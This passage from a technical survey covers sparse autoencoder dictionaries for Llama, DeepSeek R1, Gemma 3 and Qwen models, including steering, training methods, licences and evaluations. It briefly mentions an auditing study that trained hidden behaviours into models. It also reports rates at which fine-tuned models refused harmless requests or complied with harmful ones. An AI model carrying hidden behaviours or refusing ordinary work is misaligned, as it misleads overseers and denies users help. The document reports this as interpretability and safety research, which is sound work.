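The best layer also depends on the task. Goodfire expects steering to work best near the middle of a model and classification to benefit from wider dictionaries in early or late layers. Users with a dictionary for only one layer must either use that layer for every task or apply its directions at another layer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added directions from the layer-50 dictionary at layer 33 because the results were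 better there.

By the rules of thumb used for Gemma Scope, running Llama 3.3 70B as far as layer 50 takes about 90 billion operations per token, and training the dictionary takes about 6.4 billion. Training a second dictionary at an earlier layer from the same pass would have raised the total by only about 7%, so computing power alone doesn't explain why Goodfire chose one layer. But a second dictionary would also have doubled the activations to store, and a steering product needs only one good layer. Dictionaries for all 80 layers would take up 344 GB, more than twice as much as the model.

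### How the steering works

Goodfire changes a latent without replacing the rest of the activation. Write $h$ for the latents' strengths and $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error, so that $x = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$. If the user changes the strengths to $\tilde{h}$ and keeps the same error, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\tilde{h} + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\tilde{h} - h).$$

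Raising one latent by 2 therefore adds twice its decoder direction and leaves the rest of that layer's activation unchanged, including whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Even a dictionary that reconstructs activations poorly can be used to steer the model without its reconstruction errors damaging the model's performance.

Removing a behaviour is harder than adding one. The Llama 3 8B dictionary often had several latents that fired on similar text. The L1 penalty allows this because it is the same for two latents at half strength as for one at full strength. Strengthening one of them was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but Goodfire frequently had to suppress several to prevent it.

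In a demonstration, Goodfire asked the 70B model about the Andromeda galaxy while strengthening a latent for pirate speech. A few pirate phrases appeared at strength 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, but at 1 many were wrong, with astronomical quantities shrunk and converted into knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, yet the language model that scored the answers for coherence and style still gave a high mark. Automated steering scores can therefore stay high as accuracy falls, unless the scorer also checks facts.

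### What Goodfire found in R1

Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but steering R1 worked only after it had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that the opening was so common in training that R1 processes it as part of the prompt. Two observations support this. The latents active in the prompt and opening differed from those active in the reasoning that followed. Tokens with unusually strong activations, which in other models come at the start of a response, appeared near the end of the opening.

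After the opening, strengthening a single latent could change what R1 did. Goodfire asked R1 for 1024 times 2 and strengthened a latent for division to make it divide instead. Goodfire also asked for the meaning of life and strengthened a latent for answering quickly to cut R1's reasoning short. Both interventions worked at some of the strengths Goodfire tried.

When Goodfire steered R1 too strongly with some latents, the model first went back to its original behaviour, and its output broke down only at still higher strengths. Other models become fixated on the strengthened concept and then incoherent. Goodfire suggests that reasoning training makes a model somewhat sensitive to its own confusion, which leads it to correct course. The company had not studied the effect systematically, and a few examples can't establish that reasoning training is the cause. McKenzie and colleagues later saw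 Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, sometimes interrupt itself under steering and return to the question.

Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, has since given a geometric explanation for the narrow range of useful steering strengths. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 podcast interview, he argues that models often arrange related concepts along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week. A straight push from Monday towards Friday cuts across the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the halfway point is only 22% as far from the centre as any real day, and the model's activations rarely fall there. Steering with an SAE latent also moves activations in a straight line, so training more latents at other layers would not remove this problem.

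### Latents removed before release

For the December 2024 API, Goodfire removed latents that were harmful or dead from its Llama dictionaries. This took out about 30% of the 8B dictionary's latents and 3.5% of the 70B dictionary's, or roughly 2,300. Goodfire doesn't report harmful and dead latents separately, so the share it judged harmful could be much smaller. *Our Approach to Safety* lists the harmful categories as dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which reflect part of the LMSYS conversations.

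Goodfire also states in the model cards for the downloadable versions that it removed toxic latents, and it invites safety researchers to request them by email. The 70B file is as large as a complete dictionary of 65,536 latents, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed entries without renumbering the others. Researchers studying how Llama handles requests for harmful content are the most likely to need the missing latents. Failing to find a latent for a violent concept doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of it. Goodfire doesn't mention filtering in the R1 model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*.

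### Memory and hardware

The dictionaries are small compared with the language models, which take up nearly all the memory. The 70B dictionary takes up 4.3 GB and adds about 1.5% to the computation per token. The R1 mathematics dictionary holds 2 × 28,672 × 7,168 weights, or 1.6 GB at 32 bits. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which the survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes as a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but different tokens need different ones, so all must be in memory.

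| Model and precision | Model weights | Dictionary | Hardware that holds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 16-bit | 141 GB | 4.3 GB | two 80 GB cards |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit | 71 GB | 4.3 GB | one 80 GB card, with little room to spare |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | 35 GB | 4.3 GB | one 48 GB card |
| DeepSeek R1, 8-bit | 671 GB | 1.6 GB | eight 141 GB cards, or sixteen 80 GB cards |
| DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | 336 GB | 1.6 GB | eight 80 GB cards |

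These estimates are the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. They exclude the memory needed for the text being processed, which is about 2.7 GB for 8,192 tokens in the 70B model at 16 bits. Lower precision changes the activations slightly, so anyone running a compressed model should measure reconstruction error before relying on the dictionary.

A user who only wants to read latents can stop the model at the dictionary's layer. For Llama, this requires loading 51 of the 80 layers, which take about 45 GB at 8-bit precision and fit on one 80 GB card. The first 38 layers of R1 take roughly 400 GB at the same precision and fit on one server with eight such cards. Steering requires the whole model, because the later layers turn the changed activation into text.

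Few independent researchers have a server of that size. Goodfire therefore also uploaded databases of the passages that most strongly activate each R1 latent, and anyone can search them on an ordinary computer. Like OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 latents, the databases show examples but don't allow experiments.

### From a hosted API to downloaded weights

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an API that ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the company's servers with the dictionaries attached. Users could search for latents and adjust them, or describe a behaviour and let the software choose the latents and strengths. Goodfire promised in its launch post to release the weights within weeks, and published them 18 days later.

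The API let researchers steer a 70-billion-parameter model without needing their own GPUs. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used it for the steering experiments in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. The dictionary's weights let researchers study modified models too, which they could not do through the API because it ran only the standard model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into copies of Llama 3.3 70B and then used Goodfire's dictionary to analyse the altered models.

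In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to its two Llama research posts that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API. The weights remained available, and in September 2026 Goodfire's Hugging Face page still listed the repositories for all three models, unchanged since early 2025. Goodfire had also added a repository for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, again covering only one layer (layer 15).

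Neuronpedia already offered a replacement for part of the service. Its *Fall Update*, from late 2025, announced support for the 70B dictionary, with steering available from 22 November. Users can send up to four prompts at a time, each of at most 256 tokens. In July 2026, Neuronpedia still offered the dictionary for browsing and search. Neuronpedia could withdraw its service too, but because the weights are public, another host or a university with two large graphics cards could take over.

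The released weights did not include everything that Ember offered. McKenzie and colleagues used Ember's contrast function to pick out 26 latents for their study, and anyone repeating that step now has to rebuild the search. Goodfire had also distributed its descriptions of the latents through Ember rather than with the weights, so Neuronpedia had to generate new ones with a Gemini model. As a result, a latent may have a different label on Neuronpedia than in an earlier paper. In August 2026, the model card for Goodfire's 8B dictionary still directed readers to Ember for the labels.

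## Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The first Gemma Scope had covered only three layers of its 27B model and three layers of one instruction-tuned model. By then the team had given basic SAE research a lower priority, but in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* the team said it hoped other researchers would find the suite useful.

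### Coverage

The table follows the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues. K again stands for 1,024 latents, so 256K is the width given as 262k in the announcement.

| Dictionary | Models | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | all ten | every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at three sites | all ten | four depths | 16K, 64K, 256K; 1M on the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 |
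| Transcoders | all ten | every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | all ten | four depths | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | all ten | four depths together | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | all layers together | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

The sites are the same as in the first suite. Both kinds of transcoder come with and without a skip connection. The four depths are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model, or layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of the 4B model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of the 27B model. At these depths, the team also trained with several seeds for one combination of width and L0.

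In the every-layer rows alone, each layer has 12 SAEs (three sites, two widths, two L0 targets) and eight transcoders. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total, so the base and instruction-tuned versions together have 188 × 20 × 2 = 7,520 dictionaries, not counting the extra ones at the four depths. McDougall and colleagues divide the weights among ten repositories, one per model, under the same CC-BY-4.0 licence as before.

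The announcement and the file names label L0 as "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) or "big" (90–150). The paper's targets fit these bands, with 10 in the small band, 50 in the medium band and both 100 and 150 in the big band. A "big" dictionary from the every-layer set can therefore be noticeably sparser than a "big" one from the four-depth set. The model card by McDougall and colleagues gives the top band as 60–150 rather than 90–150, but each dictionary's configuration file lists its exact L0. Researchers should report that number instead of the label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), for instance, specifies a width of 16,384 and an L0 between 10 and 20 for the dictionaries it uses at every layer.

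### Storage and parameters

On Google DeepMind's website, McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The first suite stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes), so the second needed roughly five times as much storage. The number of parameters also grew, from the hundreds of billions that Google DeepMind (2024) reported for the first suite. The team reported training compute and a count of latents for the first suite, but neither for the second.

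"Over a trillion" also seems low. A 256K dictionary for the 27B model's residual stream has 2 × 262,144 × 5,376 weights, or about 2.8 billion. Two of these at each of 62 layers have 350 billion weights in total. The MLP-output SAEs and transcoders of the same width for the same base model add about another trillion. The stated total is therefore either a loose lower bound or a count that omits some versions of each dictionary.

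### Matryoshka training

Wide dictionaries are prone to feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small model trained on children's stories, where a latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily" in a wider dictionary that had a separate latent for that name.

Their remedy is to train several nested dictionaries at once. They choose sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width, and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own for every $m$ in the list:

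$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\,1:m} f_{1:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term is OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose "Lily" has the activation (1, 1), where (1, 0) represents female words and (0, 1) represents whatever is particular to Lily. An ordinary SAE can learn a latent with direction (1, 1) and leave the general latent for female words inactive. This reconstructs the token perfectly with one active latent instead of the two needed to keep the concepts separate. Now suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the general latent. Its squared error is 2 if that latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, so training favours keeping the general latent active as long as the sparsity penalty for one more latent is below 1.

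Bussmann and colleagues report slightly worse reconstruction in exchange. Google used "a version of" this training loss, but the technical paper doesn't give the formula or the nested sizes. The paper does show that, as expected, latents with low index numbers in the 1B model's dictionaries fire much more often than later ones, though they aren't strictly sorted by frequency.

### Penalties on sparsity and frequency

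The first suite's penalty grew in proportion to the number of active latents, so the team had to find by trial which coefficient produced a given L0. In the second, McDougall and colleagues set a target $L^*$ and penalised departures from it:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\bigl(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L^*\bigr)^2.$$

With a target of 50 active latents, the penalty is 4λ at 40 or 60 and 100λ at 100. According to the paper, the factor $2/L^*$ was chosen so that the push towards sparsity at twice the target is about as strong as under the old penalty. With the formula as printed, the two penalties are equal at that point, but the new one is four times as steep.

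Neither penalty prevents a few latents from firing very often. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add as much to it as one that fires on 19% and one that fires on 1%. In research notes from earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$:

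$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term equals the ordinary one. If $p_0$ is 10%, the total penalty is 0.40λ for the even pair and 0.56λ for the uneven pair. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic L0 penalty as the main one and added a second penalty aimed at frequent latents. They don't give the second penalty's exact form.

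With an "aggressive" version of this second penalty, no latent in the residual-stream dictionaries they measured fired on more than 10% of tokens in a test on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. It is less clear whether the penalty improves the dictionaries. Smith and colleagues warned that it might simply split one uninterpretable frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most frequent latents come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and that they span much the same part of the activation space regardless of the training seed. If these latents reflect something real in the model, a dictionary without them has to represent it another way or leave it out.

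### Chat dictionaries

To make the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma 3 model generate its own replies. They then fine-tuned the base model's dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model's activations over these conversations. Every base dictionary has a chat counterpart made this way. For the first suite's chat dictionaries, the team had instead used ordinary documents with chat markers added.

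Smith and colleagues had compared several ways of doing this on Gemma 2 9B. Training from scratch on chat data and fine-tuning an existing dictionary improved the detection of harmful requests by about the same amount, so they recommended fine-tuning as the easier option. They also tried resetting some latents at random before fine-tuning, in case the old ones could not change enough to learn chat-specific concepts. This did not clearly change detection, and it lowered the automated interpretability scores.

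Fine-tuning also makes it easier to compare a base model with its chat version, because each chat latent started as the base latent with the same number. But a latent can drift during fine-tuning, so a researcher should check that the two still activate on similar text. The evaluations in the technical paper use pretraining text unless otherwise noted, so they give little evidence of how well the chat dictionaries reconstruct real conversations.

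McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned "a select few" dictionaries to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations. Their loss combines the squared reconstruction error (MSE) with the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}.$$

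The factor α, which training treats as a constant, rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so β directly sets the relative weight of the two. The paper's list of dictionaries doesn't show which ones were trained this way.

### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Training a separate SAE on each layer produces many duplicate latents, because a concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers can get a latent in each of ten dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on several layers together. In their hypothetical example, two concepts combine to form a third over a few layers. Per-layer SAEs would use 13 latents to represent this, while an ideal crosscoder would use three. A crosscoder might also recover a concept that several layers build jointly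 and no single layer represents fully.

The original crosscoder reads all its layers at once. Google's crosscoders are "weakly causal", which means that each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones:

$$f^{k} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{k}\,x^{k} + b_{\text{enc}}^{k}), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} f^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

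A cross-layer transcoder has the same structure but predicts MLP outputs. Each latent reads the input to one layer's MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this design to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These dictionaries are large because each layer has a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. $L$ layers therefore require $L(L+1)/2$ matrices, compared with $L$ for separate dictionaries. A four-layer crosscoder has 10 instead of 4. A cross-layer transcoder for the 26-layer 1B model has 351 instead of 26, and one for the 62-layer 27B model would have 1,953 instead of 62. This growth probably explains why Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models and limited its crosscoders to four layers.

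Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders on the older Gemma 2 models. One with 2 million latents for the 2B model would take about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. One with 5 million latents for the 9B model would take about 3,800 hours, or $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, which is about a tenth of the compute for the whole first Gemma Scope.

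### Making multi-layer dictionaries affordable

McDougall and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the computing resources required. The first is to use sparse kernels, low-level routines adapted from OpenAI's SAE work. An ordinary decoder multiplies every latent's direction by its strength, even when the strength is zero. A sparse kernel fetches only the directions of active latents, about one in 5,000 at a width of 256K and an L0 of 50. According to the paper, computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

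Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights to store, so the team also divided each decoder's latents among many chips, as it had for the first suite's wide dictionaries, and split the batch as little as possible. One drawback is that each chip chooses its most active latents separately, so a fairly strong latent can be dropped on a chip with many stronger ones while a weaker latent stays active on another chip.

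It is unclear how much of the release depended on sparse kernels. These kernels work best when the number of active latents is known in advance, as in BatchTopK, which keeps the $K \times B$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues write that the final release contains only JumpReLU dictionaries and that extending the kernels to JumpReLU brought no benefit at their scale. They also write that they typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards.

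The third saving came from starting with trained single-layer dictionaries. Matryoshka training puts the more general latents first, so the team could take the first part of each layer's dictionary. Joining these parts directly gave many latents for the same concept at different layers. To avoid this, the team worked upwards from the earliest layer, and each time it chose a latent, it ruled out the most similar latent in each later layer. Similarity was the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction. The team started training with a high L0 target, based on the combined L0 of the chosen latents, and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

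At the end of training, the crosscoder's decoder directions were still fairly close to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training was too short, or the starting point too influential, for the dictionary to reach a different solution. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

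There is also some doubt about how much crosscoders gain from spanning layers. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that their original crosscoder design needed about twice the compute of separate SAEs to describe individual layers equally well, though it described the model as a whole with far fewer active latents. The weakly causal version needed an amount of compute between the two. *fmxcoders* later reported that latents in standard crosscoders depend on only one or two layers on average, even when their decoder weights are spread evenly across layers. Each latent in Google's design reads only one layer, so this result bears on that design only indirectly.

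### What the evaluations found

For the 1B model's residual-stream dictionaries, greater width and higher L0 both improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores. Rarer latents were slightly easier to interpret than frequent ones. Skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0 in both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, which agrees with EleutherAI's results. In the cross-layer version, each skip connection links an MLP's input only to that MLP's output.

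The team also compared the transcoders in attribution graphs, which map how a model reached a particular prediction. The nodes are active latents, input tokens, reconstruction errors and possible outputs, and the edges are the direct effects of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence by taking the absolute size of every edge and scaling the edges into each node to add up to 1. With these values in a matrix $A$, the total influence along paths of every length is

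$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

If a latent supplies 10% of the output's input directly, and half the input of a second latent that supplies another 40% of the output's input, the first latent's influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

McDougall and colleagues ranked the latents in each graph by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. The published comparison covers a single prompt, in which the instruction-tuned 1B model has to complete an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar advantage in an Anthropic model. On a question about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

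A shorter path isn't always more accurate. In the capital-city graph, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged the Copenhagen latents into the first layer and hid this interaction, which may be part of how the model works. Both kinds of graph also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show that a name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that position.

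*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders, including Google's for Gemma 3, and found that many latents closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. In late layers, such latents accounted for 58% of latent activations in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B. On the 4B model, keeping only the strongest neurons and adding a trained linear correction changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases, and at practical sparsity levels Google's transcoders left less of an attribution graph's influence unexplained than the neurons did. For circuits in late layers, it may be worth trying the neurons first, since they need no dictionary.

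### Which dictionary to choose

Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four-depth set, with a width of 256K and medium L0, for finding latents linked to a behaviour, steering the model or interpreting a direction found by another method. The model card suggests a width of either 64K or 256K. For tracing circuits, Google DeepMind recommends the every-layer transcoders with skip connections. Wider transcoders give a more detailed picture, but they can require so much computation on larger models that 16K may be the better choice.

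Medium L0 is available only at the four depths. At layer 20 of the 27B model, for example, the only L0 targets are 10 and 100. The model card's file names can also mislead new users. Folders such as `resid_post` hold the four-depth sets, while those ending in `_all` cover every layer. The loading example for the 4B model tries to load layer 12 from the four-depth folder, which doesn't include that layer for the 4B model. The example may come from the 270M model's page, where layer 12 is one of the four.

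## Qwen-Scope for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for seven of its language models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the suite mainly as a set of tools for model developers. The paper mostly covers experiments in classifying text, comparing benchmarks and training models, while Google's papers mostly describe the SAEs themselves.

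### Coverage

Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of dictionaries, two per model, and each group has one dictionary for every layer. Each dictionary is a TopK SAE on the residual stream after its layer.

| Model | Version | Layers | Vector length | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | base | 28 | 2,048 | 32,768 latents, K = 50 | 32,768 latents, K = 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 36 | 4,096 | 65,536, K = 50 | 65,536, K = 100 |
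| Qwen3.5-2B | base | 24 | 2,048 | 32,768, K = 50 | 32,768, K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | base | 32 | 4,096 | 65,536, K = 50 | 65,536, K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | instruct | 64 | 5,120 | 81,920, K = 50 | 81,920, K = 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | base | 48 | 2,048 | 32,768, K = 50 | 131,072, K = 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | base | 40 | 2,048 | 32,768, K = 50 | 131,072, K = 100 |

The models have 272 layers in total, with two dictionaries per layer, which makes 544 dictionaries. They contain about 26 million latents if each width is counted once per layer, as Google did to get 30 million for Gemma Scope. Qwen-Scope has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs, so a researcher can see that a concept appears between two layers but not which sublayer added it.

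Six of the models have dictionaries only for the base version and Qwen3.5-27B only for the instruct version, so no model has both. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate Alibaba team, partly fills this gap with JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These cover three sites at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, but only the residual stream at layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model. The team trained them on public educational web text and in June 2026 promised to release the weights within months.

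### Mixture-of-experts models

The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, like DeepSeek R1. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of the layer's many MLPs, called experts, and the layer adds their combined output to the residual stream. "A3B" means about 3 billion parameters are active for each token.

Qwen-Scope's dictionaries read the residual stream after the experts' outputs are added to it, so they work as they would on a dense model but can't show which expert contributed to a latent. They may still help explain the router's choices, since *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that SAE latents predict a token's experts better than short token sequences do, and better than equally sparse selections of neurons or principal components.

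The activation vectors are as short as those of Qwen3-1.7B, so a dictionary with 131,072 latents takes up only 2.1 GB at 32 bits. Deng and colleagues added this width, an expansion factor of 64, to capture finer distinctions. The wider dictionaries also have twice the K of the narrower ones, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. For the other five models, the two groups of dictionaries differ only in K.

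### What the paper leaves out

The paper gives no figures for computing power, storage or training tokens. It describes the training text only as a sample of in-house pretraining data. That data is unpublished, as is the training data for Gemma Scope.

Alibaba Cloud's announcement gives the number of tokens as 0.5 billion, an eighth of what Google used for its smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. The 544 dictionaries have about 253 billion weights. If each one trained on 0.5 billion tokens, the total by the usual rule of thumb is

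$$6 \times 2.53 \times 10^{11} \times 5 \times 10^{8} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations,}$$

or just over 1% of Gemma Scope's compute. This excludes trial runs and the cost of running Qwen.

Half a billion training tokens may be enough by the usual measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries of similar width for Qwen3-8B. One design scored 0.984 on loss recovered and 0.852 on automated interpretability with 5 million tokens, and 0.989 and 0.866 with 500 million. According to the study's subtitle, such scores don't guarantee that a second training run would find the same latents.

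Deng and colleagues report that almost all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents, but they publish no FVU or delta loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured FVU for six of the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, with and without the roughly 0.8% of tokens that have the longest activation vectors.

| Layer | K | FVU, all tokens | FVU, longest vectors removed |
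|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 100 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

When training the dictionaries, the Qwen team excluded extremely long activation vectors, most of which come from the first token of a passage. These few tokens dominate any average that includes them. At layer 7, a single direction holds 99.7% of the variance because of them, and the dictionaries reconstruct them so badly that always guessing the average activation would do better. At layer 30, the all-token figure is misleadingly good. The last column is the better guide to ordinary text.

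The paper doesn't state the cutoff for excluding a vector. At layers 7 and 18, Delisle and Tan got the same results with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, so the exact value may not matter much there. Anyone who replaces Qwen's activations with reconstructions should leave these tokens unchanged.

### Licence

Qwen-Scope's terms are more restrictive than those of Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. Qwen lists the licence as "other", under the name "qwen", on the model card for the widest Qwen3-30B-A3B dictionaries. A caution on the card prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits generating harmful content, including content that violates "socialist core values". Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and the project owner keeps the right of final interpretation. Qwen attaches the same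 caution to the Qwen3.5-2B dictionaries.

The first prohibition, read literally, could apply to a company that steers a commercial product, which is close to what the paper recommends. Such a company has good reason to check with Alibaba first, as do safety researchers who make a model produce harmful text to study it.

### Classifying toxic text

Deng and colleagues tested whether a few latents could serve as a toxicity classifier. They took 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, using 4,000 to select latents and 1,000 for testing. Half the texts in each set were toxic. They scored each latent by the share of toxic texts in which it fired at least once, minus the same share for clean texts. A latent that fires in 80% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.75. They kept the top one to ten latents at a layer and labelled a text toxic if any of them fired.

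In English, the best layer reached an F1 above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. Labelling every text toxic would score 0.67 on this test. Latents selected in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Using a tenth of the selection data preserved about 99% of the performance.

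Choosing the best layer by its test score slightly inflates the result. The layer with the largest gap in firing rates, which can be found without test data, was usually the best layer or one close to it.

A more serious weakness is that the paper does not compare the classifier with a simpler method. Deng and colleagues point out that their classifier needs no extra training, but it does need labelled examples, and training a probe on the same 4,000 texts would take very little compute. The experiment therefore shows that a few latents track toxicity, but not whether a developer gains anything by using them.

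### Comparing benchmarks

A benchmark is redundant, in the paper's sense, if a small sample of its questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. Measuring this directly means running many models on every question. Deng and colleagues instead run one model and record which latents are active on the last token of each question. If $F$ is the number of distinct latents the whole benchmark activates and $c_n$ is the average share of them that $n$ random questions activate, the redundancy score for $N$ questions is

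$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n.$$

Suppose two benchmarks each have 1,000 questions and their coverage grows steadily from zero to 100%. The sum is about 500 for both. If the first activates 1,000 latents and the second 2,000, their scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second, more varied benchmark counts as less redundant.

Across 17 benchmarks, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured from the performance of 26 model checkpoints. With so few benchmarks, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.95. The checkpoints differed only in training steps and data mixture, so they may not represent models from different companies.

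The paper doesn't compare the score with any simpler predictor, such as benchmark size. A fixed number of questions is a smaller share of a larger benchmark, which raises its measured redundancy, and $\hat{R}$ also tends to rise with $N$. Size can't be the whole explanation, because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and low redundancy. A correlation for size alone, or for similarity in the questions' wording, would show how much the latents add.

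The same method can compare two benchmarks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shares 63% of its active latents with the harder MATH benchmark, but only 10% of MATH's latents are active on GSM8K. Deng and colleagues conclude that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but they don't report rankings with and without it. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with similarity in model scores, or 0.76 after they controlled for general ability.

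### Writing safety training data

For safety training, Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related latents that the existing examples never activated. A language model wrote new prompts from the descriptions of those latents, and the team kept only prompts that activated the intended latent. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety data.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
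|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

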